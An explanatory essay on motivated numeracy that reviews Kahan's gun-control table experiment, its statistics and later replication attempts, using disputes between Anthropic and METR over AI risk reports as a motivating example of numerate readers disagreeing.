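# Numeracy and motivated reasoning: from the gun-control experiment to readers of AI evaluation reports

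## The question and the ideas behind it

Motivated reasoning means processing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. Psychologists have found signs of it in smokers reading about the dangers of smoking and in opponents of the death penalty reading about deterrence. Numeracy is the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and three colleagues, more numerate participants split further along party lines over a table about gun control than less numerate ones did, even though people who can work out what the numbers show ought to be harder to mislead. This led to the claim, called motivated numeracy, that more numerate people show a larger gap between how well they read welcome and unwelcome results. A result is welcome when its correct reading supports what the reader would like to be true, and unwelcome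 when its correct reading contradicts it.

People who read safety tests of AI models tend to be good with numbers, but they disagree, and many have a stake in the answer. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research well enough to be dangerous. Most of the company's tests for this had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

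METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the same survey and thought it showed very little. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer, "<50% chance", covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. The survey's title and wording also suggested the expected answer, and Anthropic had followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field.

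A similar disagreement followed over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

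Neither episode proves that anyone's wishes influenced their interpretation. The two organisations may have had different standards of evidence or started with different expectations. But both employ highly numerate people, so poor numeracy is unlikely to explain why they differed. Would more skill with numbers bring such readers closer together or drive them further apart?

### AI evaluation reports and their readers

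An AI evaluation report is a document giving test results on an AI model's abilities or behaviour. Developers publish their own, often called "system cards", and outside evaluators publish assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers how much the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it can do AI research and attack computer systems, how it responds to harmful requests, and how it behaves when acting as an agent on a user's computer. The report includes judgments as well as measurements. Anthropic judged, for instance, that the model could assist with known weapons but not with novel ones, and that its research ability remained "far from substituting" for the company's own scientists. Such judgments can change, as they did three weeks earlier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where the company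 raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents.

A stake is anything a reader gains or loses by the conclusion. For a developer's managers, it may be a release date and the revenue that depends on it, though a harmful release would hurt them too. Regulators can suffer for missing a danger or for obstructing a harmless product. An outside evaluator needs access from developers and needs everyone else to trust its independence. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication during the review of the staff survey, but did not use it. An alarming result would help the reputations of researchers who have publicly warned about AI, and a reassuring one might hurt them. Independent commentators also read these documents, sometimes with distrust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed one part of a system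 card review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

### Motivated reasoning

Having a stake can make a reader more careful or more partial. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that shaped later research, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals often improve reasoning. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people judging a simulated murder trial gave less undue weight to what they heard first if they expected to justify their verdict to others. This worked only if they were told before they received the evidence. People told afterwards judged no better than people who weren't told at all, so expecting to justify a verdict seems to help by changing how people take in the evidence.

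On Kunda's account, people with directional goals cannot believe something merely because they would like to. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, searching their memory for facts and rules of inference that favour the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is biased. If they cannot build a plausible case, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Skill with numbers could therefore help or hinder accuracy, because it makes the right answer easier to find but may also help people justify the answer they want.

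*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that a person can badly want to be right and also badly want one side to win. Researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the second, directional goal dominates. According to the paper, this seems most common where the information is ambiguous. AI evaluations contain plenty of ambiguity. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

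It is harder to show that a wish affected someone's judgment. An engineer who hopes a model is safe usually also thinks it is safe, and either the hope or the prior belief (what a reader thought likely before seeing the data) could make an alarming result look doubtful. Kunda tried to separate the two with an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as mild. This is decent evidence that wishes affected the women's judgment, though it depends on the men having had similar beliefs. A 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, tested this more directly by asking people separately what they believed about a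 policy and what they wanted. Both affected how they rated a study of the policy.

### Numeracy and how psychologists test it

Numeracy tests are short sets of word problems. One item, which appears in *Socio-affective and cognitive predictors of social adaptation in vulnerable contexts*, asks how often a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls. Other items have an intuitive answer that is wrong. For example, one asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five. Tests include these items because numeracy, as Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) use the term in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, includes both the ability to calculate and the habit of checking an intuition against the numbers.

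An item on a numeracy test separates people best when about half of them get it right, and a test of easy items cannot rank people who answer all of them correctly. Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023), in *The numeric understanding measures*, found existing tests too easy for some groups and too hard for others. They cite an estimate that 29% of American adults can manage only simple operations such as counting and sorting. Most AI researchers would probably get close to full marks on a test that suits the general public, so a study that used one could show little about whether numeracy changes how they read evaluation reports. Asking people to rate their own numeracy does not solve this, because self-ratings seem to track the motivation to use numbers more than the skill.

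### Contingency tables

The gun-control experiment tested its participants on a contingency table, a table of counts. This one had two rows (treated, untreated) and two columns (better, worse). In an invented example, a company installs a safety patch on 260 of its AI agents, leaves another 105 unpatched, and checks a month later whether each agent is taking fewer or more unsafe actions.

| | Better | Worse |
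|---|---|---|
| Patched | 200 | 60 |
| Not patched | 90 | 15 |

On these figures, agents did better without the patch. The right method is to compare the rates of improvement in the two rows, which are 77% for patched agents and 86% for unpatched ones. The patch can look like a success because far more patched agents got better than got worse (200 against 60), and far more patched agents than unpatched ones got better (200 against 90). But the first comparison uses only the top row, so it ignores what happened without the patch, and the second uses only the left column, so it ignores how much larger the patched group was.

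According to Kahan and colleagues, most people use one of the two shortcuts, so they chose numbers for which both give the wrong answer. Readers who like the shortcut's answer have little reason to keep calculating, while those who dislike it have a reason to look again but need some numeracy to find the mistake.

### The question as a formula

Give such a table to many readers, record each one's numeracy and whether the correct answer is welcome to that person, and the question becomes measurable:

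probability of a correct reading = a + b(numeracy) + c(welcome) + d(numeracy × welcome)

Numeracy is 0 for a less numerate reader and 1 for a more numerate one, and welcome is 0 for an unwelcome result and 1 for a welcome one. *a* is how often less numerate readers get an unwelcome result right, and *b* is what numeracy adds to that. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results is *c* among less numerate readers and *c* + *d* among more numerate ones, so *d* is how much the gap changes with numeracy. Statisticians call *d* an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one factor depends on another.

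Three invented patterns illustrate *d*. Each cell gives the percentage of readers who interpreted the table correctly, first when the result was unwelcome and then when it was welcome.

| Pattern | Less numerate | More numerate | d, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill helps equally | 35 and 50 | 60 and 75 | 0 |
| Skill helps only with welcome data | 35 and 50 | 35 and 75 | +25 |
| Skill closes the gap | 35 and 50 | 75 and 75 | −15 |

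If numerical skill helps equally with welcome and unwelcome data, numerate people read data more accurately than others but have the same 15-point bias. If it helps only with welcome data, a pattern called motivated numeracy, they do no better than less numerate people on results they dislike, and their bias grows to 40 points. If skill eliminates the bias, teaching people to handle numbers would correct it.

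In every row of that table, less numerate readers do worse with unwelcome results than with welcome ones, and so does the whole group when averaged over numeracy. Evidence that people misread unwelcome data therefore does not show that numerate people do so more. The bias itself has fairly good support, but most attempts to repeat the numeracy result have failed. Part of the difficulty is that, with readers split evenly among the four groups, estimating *d* takes about four times as many people as estimating the average gap with the same precision.

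The size of *d* also depends on whether the effect of numeracy is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose numeracy raises correct readings from 50% to 70% for unwelcome results and from 80% to 90% for welcome ones. The gain for unwelcome results is twice as large in percentage points, but the two gains are about equal in odds, which slightly more than double in both cases. Researchers often analyse right-or-wrong answers in odds because a straight-line formula can predict probabilities above 100%. Two teams could therefore describe the same data differently without either making a mistake.

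### Reading, believing and explaining away

A reader who interprets the patch table correctly sees that agents without the patch did better, but may not come to think the patch is less likely to work. The reader may instead explain the result away by objecting that a month was too short or that the company had patched its most troublesome agents first.

Explaining away a result can be sound. METR's complaints about the staff survey, for example, were good criticisms of its method. A double standard is the sign of motivated reasoning. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deterred crime and another finding that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods of the study they disagreed with, citing small samples or missing controls. In a later experiment on caffeine and disease,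 readers threatened by the result rated the study's methods as less sound than other readers did, even though they understood the study well enough to tell its stronger features from its weaker ones.

The dispute over the 16 staff members is a small example of all this. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This was a misreading, which METR classed as a significant issue and expected the company to correct. Setting aside the five first answers was a judgement about how much weight they deserved, and it may have been right. METR and Anthropic agreed on the belief that mattered most, that the risk was very low.

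How wishes affect belief is less clear. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal that wishes cannot directly affect how people update their beliefs, but act earlier, when people choose and weigh the evidence. The gun-control task does not address that question, because it asked participants only which of two statements the table supported. Someone who picked the right one could still think the study worthless.

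## The original gun-control experiment

Americans often disagree along party lines about questions of fact, such as whether burying nuclear waste is safe, even when good evidence exists. Kahan and colleagues designed their experiment to test two explanations. One is that much of the public understands science poorly. If so, party differences should be smaller among people who are good with numbers. The other is identity-protective cognition, Kahan's term for motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that voter can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. Numerate people have as much reason as anyone to share their group's opinion, and they are better at finding support for it, so if this explanation is right, party differences should be larger among them.

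### Participants and design

The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 US adults and ran the study online from late April to mid-May 2013. The participants' average age was 48, and 36% called themselves Democrats, 28% Republicans and 30% independents. Kahan and colleagues combined each person's party with how liberal or conservative they said they were into a single left-right scale.

Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test, made up of the usual eight questions plus one from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of trick questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem. On average they answered 3.7 correctly. Scores followed a bell curve across the range, so the test could distinguish between people at most levels of skill. People on the political right scored slightly higher than people on the left, by 0.3 of a question.

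Each participant then read about one of two fictional studies. In one, medical researchers gave a new skin cream to some patients with rashes and not to others, and two weeks later counted how many in each group had got better or worse. In the other, a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers compared cities that had recently passed such a ban with cities that had not, and counted how many in each group saw crime rise or fall over the next year. Participants had to pick one of two statements. In the gun version, one statement said that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall than cities without one, and the other said that they were more likely to see it rise.

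Both studies used the same four numbers. To reverse a result, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, which made four versions in all. *Conditional probability experiment*, a set of teaching notes, reproduces all four. This is the version in which the cream makes rashes worse:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

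Each person saw only one version, since anyone who saw two might have noticed the swapped headings. The drawback is that nobody read both a welcome and an unwelcome result, so any bias shows up only as a difference between groups. The skin-cream versions served as a check, because liberals and conservatives have no reason to want different answers about a rash cream. If they differ on guns but not on the cream, a difference in skill at reading tables is unlikely to be the cause.

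### Working through the table

Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better. Of the 128 who did not, 107 (83.6%) got better, so patients did worse with the cream. Mother Jones' *Science Confirms* (2013) gives the ratio of patients who got better to those who got worse as about three to one with the cream and about five to one without it. Both common shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or 223 with 107, make the cream look helpful, as they did with the safety patch.

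The gun tables work the same way. In the version where the ban cuts crime, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75. In the cities without one, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime fell in 25.2% of the cities with a ban and 16.4% of the others. This result favors the ban, although crime rose in most cities of both kinds.

At a glance, this table seems to show the ban failing, so liberals have a reason to look again. Conservatives have that reason when the headings are swapped. The first impression is always wrong in this experiment, so a result that a reader would welcome always looks unwelcome at first. According to Mother Jones, Kahan suspected that numerate people who chose the wrong answer had mostly stopped at the convenient one, rather than working out the right one and refusing to accept it.

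This design limits what the experiment can show. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, point out that it tested people only on data that were hard to interpret and perhaps misleading. If the shortcuts had given the right answer, numerate readers who disliked that answer would have checked it and found it correct, and those who liked it would have been right without checking. Numeracy might then have narrowed the gap.

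### How strong the fictional evidence was

The table has a correct answer, but the evidence for it is weak. Across both groups, 330 of 426 patients (77.5%) got better. If the cream had no effect, we would expect about 231 of its 298 users to get better. The actual number was 223, so the evidence against the cream is a shortfall of about eight patients.

A standard test compares the difference between the two rates with the variation that chance alone would produce:

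z = (0.836 − 0.748) / √[0.775 × 0.225 × (1/298 + 1/128)] ≈ 1.98

A *z* of 1.98 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.05, which means that if the cream did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. With a continuity correction, a common adjustment for patient counts being whole numbers, the *p*-value is about 0.06. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05, and this one falls just below or just above that threshold depending on whether the correction is used.

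A trained statistician could therefore fairly call the data weak, but participants could not give that answer because they had to choose between better and worse. Both statements are about which group was "more likely" to improve, and taken literally, that question has a right answer however small the groups are. But someone who knows about sampling error might still see little reason to prefer either statement as a conclusion about the cream.

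The gun study is even weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the cities chose whether to ban handguns, while the medical researchers decided who got the cream. For instance, cities with rising crime might be more likely to pass a ban.

These objections are equally strong whichever way the column headings are arranged. They could explain why numerate people did worse on guns than on skin cream, but not why liberals and conservatives gave different answers, unless people raised them mainly against results they disliked. That would be the kind of double standard that Lord, Ross and Lepper found in their death-penalty study.

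### Accuracy on skin cream and on guns

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Yu and Opfer (2024) note in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* that a reader who is misled by a shortcut does worse than one who ignores the numbers and guesses.

Numeracy helped people read the skin-cream table, but mainly at the top of the scale. Only 48% of those who got at least four numeracy questions right (roughly the top half) read the table correctly, compared with 75% of those who got seven or more right (the top tenth).

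On guns, 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, an 18-point drop. This is the simplest sign that the subject interfered with people's use of their skill, but it rests on few people. A tenth of the sample is about 110 participants, and roughly half of them saw a gun table, so the drop has a margin of error of about 17 points. Splitting those who saw a gun table by politics and by version leaves about 14 people in each group.

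Kahan and colleagues therefore used a statistical model based on all 1,111 participants to predict how often people at two levels of numeracy would answer correctly. "High numeracy" meant seven questions right, which is enough for the top tenth, and "low numeracy" meant three, which is only just below the average of 3.7. The labels are a little misleading, because the comparison is between very numerate people and fairly ordinary ones. A "liberal Democrat" or "conservative Republican" in these predictions is someone one standard deviation from the average on the political scale, which is clearly to one side but not extreme.

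### The gap between welcome and unwelcome results

Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the result was welcome than when it was unwelcome (95% confidence interval ±14). Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points (±10). The difference between the two gaps, 20 points (±16), is the interaction, *d*, which is the evidence for motivated numeracy. On the skin-cream table, liberals and conservatives did not differ noticeably at either level of numeracy.

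The journal article gives these gaps as percentages, as in "45% more likely", but the 2013 working paper by Kahan and colleagues makes clear that they are percentage points. If someone's chance of being right rises from 30% to 75%, for example, it increases by 45 percentage points but becomes two and a half times as high.

Results varied a good deal around the averages. The following approximate predictions, calculated from the article's coefficients, show the percentage of people who read each table correctly. They can differ by a percentage point or two from the article's own figures, which came from a simulation.

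| Table and reader | Three questions right | Seven questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Ban cuts crime, liberal (welcome) | 40 | 72 |
| Ban cuts crime, conservative (unwelcome) | 19 | 20 |
| Ban raises crime, conservative (welcome) | 63 | 86 |
| Ban raises crime, liberal (unwelcome) | 35 | 46 |
| Skin cream, average of both versions | 31 | 64 |

The conclusion is the same whether the effect is measured in odds or percentage points. Averaged over the two gun tables, a welcome result multiplies the odds of a correct reading by about three for people with low numeracy and by about eight for people with high numeracy.

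By the article's figures, the gap between liberals and conservatives grew with numeracy by 29 points in the table where the ban cut crime, but by only 10 points in the table where it raised crime. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the two tables really differ, but the second table provides only weak evidence that the effect is general.

### Numerate people did not do worse

Numeracy improved accuracy a lot on welcome results and little or not at all on unwelcome ones, which widened the gap between them. On welcome results, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points (±16) more likely to be right than less numerate conservatives, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points (±20) more likely to be right than less numerate liberals. On unwelcome results, the advantages were 3 points (±16) and 11 points (±20). Popular accounts often get this wrong. For example, the title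 of Overstreet and Muller's video, *On These Questions, Smarter People Do Worse*, suggests that numerate people were less accurate than others on unwelcome data, which the experiment did not find.

"Little or not at all" is also uncertain. The interval for liberals runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 31, and a gain of 31 would be about as large as the gain on welcome data. In an appendix, Kahan and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough to treat a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. That may be reasonable for a simple correlation across all 1,111 people, but it is hard to defend for a comparison among people on one political side who saw one of the four tables.

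Numerate people did lose more accuracy than others when the gun result was unwelcome, which may be the source of the confusion. For participants who got seven numeracy questions right, predicted accuracy falls from 64% on skin cream to about 33% on unwelcome gun results, averaged over the two tables. For ordinary participants, who got three right, it falls only from 31% to 27%. They had less accuracy to lose, because most of them got the table wrong even when it was about skin cream.

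Both groups were more accurate on welcome gun-control results than on skin-cream results, with about 79% of the very numerate and 52% of the less numerate answering correctly. So the less numerate group was also biased, but mostly in being more accurate when the result was welcome.

### An effect that Kahan and colleagues did not predict

One of the two gun tables was easier than the other. People with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban cut crime. In the model, about 53% of them were right in the first case and 28% in the second. The skin-cream tables showed no difference that large. Less numerate participants did better on one version by 9 points (±14), which could easily be chance.

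Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a handgun ban to fail. Someone with that expectation would be suspicious of a table that seemed at first to show a ban working, but would accept one that seemed to show it failing.

If this is right, prior belief alone can have a large effect. It changed accuracy among people in the political middle, who had no obvious party reason to want either answer, by about as much as politics did at low numeracy. This also makes the party gap harder to interpret, because liberals and conservatives probably differ in what they expect a ban to do as well as in what they want it to do. Kahan and colleagues asked about neither, and inferred from each person's politics which result they would welcome.

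The effect also complicates comparisons within one party. *Politics makes you stupid, but only if you’re smart*, a physicist's blog post from September 2013, observed that the published graph showed liberals becoming much more biased with numeracy but conservatives only slightly more. Comparing members of one party across the two tables mixes bias with the difference in difficulty. This hides much of the gap for liberals, whose welcome table was the harder one, and exaggerates it for conservatives. Kahan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing liberals with conservatives on the same table. The difference in difficulty might not affect how fast each party's gap grows with numeracy, and in the fitted model both gaps grow by a little over 20 points. The ends of the curves are a poor guide because so few people on each side were very numerate.

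### What one study with an interval of ±16 can bear

The interval for the interaction runs from 4 points to 36. It excludes zero, so the study is evidence against the idea that numeracy reduces political bias on a task like this one, but the size of the effect is much less clear. An interaction of 4 points would raise the gap from 25 points at low numeracy to 29 at high numeracy, a barely noticeable change, while an interaction of 36 would raise it to 61.

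The ±16 interval also does not account for how the model was chosen. Kahan and colleagues looked at plots of the data, saw that numeracy seemed to help only above about five correct answers, and added terms that let its effect follow a curve. This was sensible, and the curved model fitted better, but choosing a model after seeing the data gives researchers more ways to find a pattern.

The experiment gives good evidence that people misread unwelcome data about guns. The party gaps of 25 points (±10) and 45 points (±14) are both far from zero, and no plausible change to the model would remove them. There is much weaker evidence that numerate people misread such data more, and most later studies, including *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, have not found that they do.

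A single failure to find the interaction means little if the study is small. If the true interaction is exactly 20 points, a second study with the same design and number of people would have about a 70% chance of a statistically significant result. If it is 10 points, the chance is less than a quarter, and a study would need about 5,800 people to reach the 80% that researchers usually aim for. After another team reported that it could not repeat his result, Kahan raised a similar objection in an email that appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He said the team's sample differed from his in size and in how widely people varied in numeracy and politics. A sample with few very numerate people or few committed partisans is unlikely to show how numeracy and partisanship combine.

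The same arithmetic should lower confidence in the original figure. In a study this size, an estimated interaction must exceed about 16 points to be statistically significant. If the true value is 10, every significant result overestimates it by at least half. Researchers planning a repeat would therefore be unwise to base their sample size on an effect of 20 points.

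## Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have published more than a dozen experiments like Kahan's since 2017, and the largest independent ones found no general sign that numeracy widens the gap.

### A dispute over 66 students

The argument about replication began with a small experiment reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017). The researchers gave each student several tables and found a general bias towards results the students liked. The bias was no stronger among the more numerate students, and the researchers wrote in the abstract that they "failed to replicate" Kahan's effect.

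In the emails reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan asked them to remove the phrase because casual readers of the abstract would conclude that his finding had not held up. Sloman agreed that the study could have had "a bigger N and more conservatives", but stood by the report. He argued that giving each student more tables partly made up for having fewer students, and that the results were systematic and opposite to Kahan's. Gelman agreed with Kahan about the use of the word "replicate".

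In *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's site, Brandt (2017) explained why the extra tables did not help much. They show more precisely how one student's accuracy changes from topic to topic, but motivated numeracy is a claim about differences between people. The study had only 66 students, of whom 1%, or about one student, were conservative. Brandt thought the experiment was useful for its main purpose, testing a way to reduce bias, but concluded that it showed little about motivated numeracy.

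A commenter on Gelman's post gave an example of the same mistake. One researcher tests 60 people and gets a *p*-value of 0.03. Another tests 20 people, gets 0.25, and announces a failure to replicate. The two effects are nearly the same size, but the second study was too small to detect the effect.

Kahan and Peters replied in 2017 in a paper whose title called rumours of "nonreplication" greatly exaggerated. They argued that a test of motivated numeracy needs a large sample with the range of numeracy and political opinion found among ordinary Americans, and that small convenience samples could explain the failures. They also reported that they had repeated the result with 1,596 people. This is the best evidence for motivated numeracy apart from the original experiment, which had a smaller sample. But as Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) note in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning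 in a Western European sample*, a replication is more persuasive when a different laboratory does it.

### What other teams tried

Most later teams changed the country, the topic or the task. Nurse and Grant (2020) tested Australians on climate change, while Connor and colleagues asked about immigration and recruited mainly in Britain. A Swedish team asked about refugees and crime. In the United States, one experiment varied the tables' difficulty, and *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) asked about the pandemic. Yu and Opfer returned to gun control, as did *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024). *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) covered five topics with a national sample.

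| Study | Participants | Political topic | Less accurate on unwelcome data? | Did numeracy widen the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | Guns | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students | Various | Yes | No |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Swedish refugee experiment | 1,015 Swedes | Refugees and crime | Yes | No, and it may have narrowed it |
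| Connor and colleagues | 746 Europeans, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Experiment on table difficulty | 1,202 Americans | Guns and three others | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Guns and four others | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Guns | Yes | No |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 people in three studies | Guns | Yes, in two studies | No |

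The table leaves out a large replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) because later authors disagree about how to describe its result. "No" in the last column means only that the researchers did not detect a wider gap.

### Five topics and a national sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet Kahan and Peters's objections. In January 2022 they recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC builds by random selection rather than from volunteers. When asked, one of the original authors agreed that the panel was representative enough for a fair test. They also registered their plans before collecting the data, which leaves less room to choose a statistical model for the interesting result it gives.

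Each participant saw one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Participants stated their position on it, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The table used Kahan's four numbers, so both shortcuts still gave the wrong answer. No one was given the skin-cream version, whereas only about 555 people in the original experiment read a political table, so the new study was more than four times as large on the comparison that matters.

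Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result was welcome, or 8.1 points after accounting for their prior beliefs. Numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points on welcome results and 11.0 points on unwelcome ones, so more numerate participants were just as biased as the others (interaction = 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point; *P* = 0.94).

Stagnaro and colleagues got the same result when they analysed odds instead of percentage points, and when they let the effect of numeracy follow a curve, as Kahan and colleagues had done. They also did not find the interaction when they analysed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

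An estimate near zero is informative only if it is precise, and here the article needs careful reading, because several of its printed confidence intervals do not fit their estimates. The interval for the overall effect of numeracy, for instance, runs from 3.5 to 7.7 points, although the estimate is 11.1. A rough margin of error for the interaction can instead come from its *P*-value. A *P*-value of 0.94 corresponds to a *z* of about 0.075, so:

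standard error ≈ 0.002 / 0.075 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

Judging by its size, this figure appears to be per standard deviation of numeracy. Kahan and colleagues compared people who got seven questions right with people who got three, a difference of a little under two standard deviations. On that scale, the original interaction was 20 points (±16), and the new one is about 0.4 points (± roughly 10).

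An interaction as large as 20 points now looks very unlikely, at least as an average across political topics. A small one is still possible, since the original interval extended down to 4 points. Averaging the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 6 points (±8). That average is probably too high, because the original estimate probably is.

### The gun table in the national sample

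A defender of the original result could reply that it was about guns, and that health care or taxation may not provoke people in the same way. Only about a fifth of the national sample, some 470 people, saw the gun topic, so that part of the study is slightly smaller than the original.

But the result on guns was further from Kahan's than the average. The interaction was −0.11 (*P* = 0.089), so the gap narrowed as numeracy rose. A welcome result raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but by only 2 points among those above it, a difference that could easily have been zero. Converted to the original scale, the interaction is about −20 points (±23), which is about the same size as the 20 points that Kahan and colleagues reported but in the opposite direction.

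This does not establish that numeracy protects people from bias about guns. For taxation, the gap seemed instead to widen with numeracy (*P* = 0.069), and for the other three topics there was no clear change. Even if numeracy had no effect on the gap for any topic, at least two of the five *P*-values would fall below 0.1 about one time in twelve. A fifth of this sample is probably too few people to settle the question for any one topic.

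For the five topics together, this answers Kahan and Peters almost completely. The sample was large, and because NORC selected people at random from the US population, their numeracy and politics should vary about as much as the country's do. The original author who approved the panel did so before anyone knew the result. For guns alone, the complaint about sample size still has some force, although a small sample does not explain why the estimate was in the wrong direction.

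### Larger tests on guns

Persson and colleagues' preregistered replication had 3,000 participants, nearly three times as many as the original. According to Yu and Opfer, it did not find a general interaction between political ideology and numeracy. Maguire and colleagues, a team that includes Persson, say it failed to find the pattern, but Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the studies with mixed results.

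Both labels can be fair, because the result can depend on the analysis. Researchers can test for motivated numeracy across all the tables at once, or fit a separate model to each table and look for the interaction there. The second approach gives more chances of a significant result. Yu and Opfer applied Persson's analysis to their own data and found a significant interaction in one of the two gun tables. In that table, the more numerate participants were less divided, which is the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts.

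With the original design, a sample of 3,000 people, the size of Persson's, would give about a 98% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction, but only about an even chance of detecting a 10-point one. The absence of a general interaction in Persson's results is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the first estimate, but much weaker evidence against one half that size.

The most recent evidence on guns comes from McKenna and Dunning, who ran three studies in which 2,799 participants interpreted numerical data from research on gun-control policies. In the first two studies, people reached accurate conclusions more often when the data suited their politics. People who were more numerate were also more accurate, and so were people who put in more effort. But neither numeracy nor effort was related to the size of the bias, and statistical training did not reduce it.

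Two further studies on guns found the bias but not the link to numeracy, which partly makes up for the small gun sample in the national study. It is therefore hard to maintain that motivated numeracy exists but appears only when the subject is guns. Yu and Opfer did find such a link when they defined a welcome result by people's prior beliefs instead of their politics, but this is a different claim from the one about group loyalty.

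### Sweden, Britain and Australia

Two of the researchers on the COVID-19 study had earlier worked on a Swedish experiment about refugees. In December 2016 their team showed 1,015 adults a table about Norwegian communities, some of which had taken in refugees, and asked whether taking in refugees was associated with more or less crime. Swedish opinion on refugees did not closely follow the left-right divide, so the team asked participants whether they saw themselves more as Swedes or as world citizens, and excluded those in the middle from the main analysis.

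The results showed a clear bias. When the table showed crime rising, 69% of the nationally oriented group read it correctly, compared with 51% of the globally oriented group. When it showed crime falling, the figures were 42% and 62%. The two groups did not differ reliably on skin cream. The gaps were more than 30 points among people who identified strongly with one side, but there was no clear gap among people who leaned slightly.

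More numerate Swedes were more accurate on both refugee tables. In the version where crime rose, the gap was about 4 points narrower for each additional numeracy question answered correctly (*p* = 0.066). In the version where crime fell, numeracy made no clear difference to the gap. The evidence that numeracy reduced bias became stronger when the team used the full range of identity answers instead of two groups. Like the gun result in the American sample, this is suggestive, but it counts against Kahan's theory more than finding no effect would.

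Connor and colleagues also looked at immigration, using online panel participants registered as British or Dutch. Half read a table about whether stricter entry checks made recent immigrants more or less radicalised, and half read one about skin cream. The team measured how much participants favoured hierarchy over equality and the individual over the group, rather than placing them on a left-right scale. Participants with egalitarian or collectivist views did worse when the table showed the stricter policy working, while those with the opposite views did better. The statistical evidence was modest, with *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two scales.

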